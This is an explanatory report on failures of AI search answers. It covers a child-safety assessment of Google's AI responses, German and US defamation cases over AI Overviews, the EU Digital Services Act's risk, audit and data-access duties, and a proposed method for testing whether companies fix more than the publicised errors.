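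*Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards* (Bonggolto, 2026) describes a larger example, Common Sense Media's 2026 assessment of Google's AI answers. The organization's researchers ran more than 2,600 searches from children's accounts with SafeSearch, Google's filter for explicit content, switched on. They found that the more than 2,100 AI responses included completed homework, inaccurate information, instructions for deepfakes and poor handling of mental health crises. They rated the features an "unacceptable risk" for children.

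Google replied that the queries were "ambiguous and contrived" and didn't reflect how people use its search engine (McNeal, 2026, *Google fires back at report claiming Search's AI tools are unsafe*). This is a fair objection to using the test to estimate how often children meet harmful answers, but a weaker one to the finding that the safeguards can fail. A child in crisis may type an unusual query, and the question about eating rocks was unusual too.

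A company can't accept every outside report of a faulty answer without checking it. In 2024, Google said that many screenshots of its AI answers were fake, including ones with dangerous advice about smoking in pregnancy and leaving dogs in cars. It encouraged people to run the searches themselves. But the same search can produce different answers, so a screenshot may be real even if others can't reproduce it. It helps if people who report a fault save the whole page and record when and where they searched.

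### Complaints that reach a court

People who are misdescribed can sue, and two German publishers did so successfully in 2026. On 20 January, someone searched for one publisher's name together with the German word for a scam. The AI overview began with "Yes" and said the company was known for dubious business practices. According to PPC Land's account of the judgment, the overview connected the publishers with other companies involved in subscription traps, although none of the linked pages did. The first source it cited didn't mention the publishers.

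The publishers' lawyer complained to Google by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process the emailed complaint and referred the publishers to an online form, which they then used. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text. Google asked for more information on 24 February.

On 28 May, the Munich Regional Court I issued a preliminary injunction forbidding Google from repeating most of the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation. German courts had usually held search engines liable only after someone notified them of an obvious infringement, but the Munich court declined to extend this protection to AI Overviews. It reasoned that an overview is Google's own content, written in its own words, and that this one contained claims found in no source. If Google weren't liable, the publishers would have had nobody to sue.

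Google argued that users know AI text can be wrong and can check the links. The court thought that readers generally have no reason to check a self-contained answer, which fits the evidence that they rarely open the sources. The court added that Google itself could compare an overview with its source pages, in effect expecting the company to do a grounding check.

Google also said that revising its machine learning had already removed the texts. The court still saw a risk that the claims would reappear, because nothing reliably prevented the algorithms from producing them again and Google hadn't promised to pay a penalty if they did.

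The ruling isn't final. Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026) reported in June that Google would appeal and regarded the errors as "specific and narrow". Digital Policy Alert's *Germany* lists the injunction as in force. Another German court soon took a different view. *LG Berlin II* (Beckmann, 2026) describes the 1 June decision, which concerned overviews that compared branded perfumes with cheap imitations. The Berlin court held that Google doesn't steer the summaries' content and merely creates the technical conditions for them. The rulings don't strictly conflict, because the Berlin case was about trademarks and applied a different legal test, but an appeal court will find support for either description of Google's role.

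American cases are at an earlier stage. James Keene, a former FBI operative, alleges that Google's AI overviews falsely said in May 2025 that he was serving a life sentence. His amended complaint of 14 October 2026 alleges that false statements continued until at least late September, long after he says he told Google about them. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that a judge let part of the case proceed in September, that Google hadn't yet responded to the new complaint, and that nothing in it has been proven. If Keene is right, the falsehood kept returning in new words for more than a year, and blocking individual answers wouldn't prevent that.

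### What the Digital Services Act requires

Defamation law can't help the parent, because an answer that leaves out the danger of sofas damages nobody's reputation. The European Union's Digital Services Act covers a wider range of harms. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. This group already included Google's search engine and Bing when the European Commission added ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). As of the end of 2026, the duties bind Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI, which has until January 2027 to comply.

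The EU's designation of ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act (DSA) clearly covers its search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. It is less clear whether the designation covers answers ChatGPT gives without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the decision doesn't appear to separate the product's functions. They argue that ordinary chat could count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would also have to assess.

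The law requires three things that bear on repairs:

- **Risk assessment.** At least once a year, the company must examine how its service could spread illegal content or harm minors, health, fundamental rights, elections or media pluralism, and then reduce the risks it finds.
- **Independent audit.** Outside auditors check each year whether the company has met its obligations.
- **Data access.** Vetted researchers can request internal data to study these risks and to judge whether the company's remedies are adequate. Other researchers, including those at non-profits, have a right to data that is publicly accessible on the service.

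Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an answer that leaves out a warning about infant sleep could plausibly count as a risk to minors or to public health. But the Act doesn't say what the answer should contain, and the company makes the first assessment of its own risks. In *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Bruns (2026) summarises a conference talk by Katrin Weller, a researcher at the German institute GESIS, who called data access helpful but imperfect. Bruns notes that it was still somewhat unclear whether the rules had improved outcomes.

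Data access may be the most useful of the three for AI search. The non-profit AlgorithmWatch is already using it to investigate whether AI Overviews harm media pluralism by taking clicks away from news sites.

### Whether pressure changes more than the publicised answer

The evidence of correction is clearest for the answers that were publicised. Google withdrew the overviews for the two liver queries within days, but reworded versions of the queries still produced overviews. The Munich injunction covers particular claims about two companies. Its reasoning could lead Google to check every overview against its sources, since any false claim might now be expensive, but there is no evidence yet on whether it has done so.

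Some evidence suggests broader change. Google's 2024 statement describes repairs to whole classes of queries, and at least some of them probably worked. Researchers' criticism in 2015 may also partly explain why overviews handle chemtrails better than 15-minute cities, but that improvement had a decade to develop.

Few audits are repeated after a repair. The *Guardian* did this on a small scale with its reworded searches. Oumi tested overviews before and after Google moved to Gemini 3, but to measure the effect of a new model rather than the repair of a reported fault. The better model still had a known weakness, as the linked sources didn't back up 56 per cent of its correct answers, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

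A proper test would follow four sets of queries: the publicised ones, rewordings of them, similar but unpublicised questions, and unrelated questions. Researchers would run each query many times before telling the company about the fault, and again after the repair. If only the answers to the publicised queries improved, the company had probably just blocked those queries. If faults on the similar questions fell from 30 to 10 per cent while those on unrelated questions fell from 20 to 15, about 15 points of the 20-point improvement on similar questions would be due to the repair and the other 5 to general changes in the model.

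Journalists could do most of this themselves if they saved enough searches before asking for comment. Hu and colleagues' questions about babies and pregnancy, each written in three versions, would be a good start. Vetted researchers in Europe could also ask Google how often it withheld overviews on a subject before and after a complaint, and from January they can ask OpenAI similar questions.
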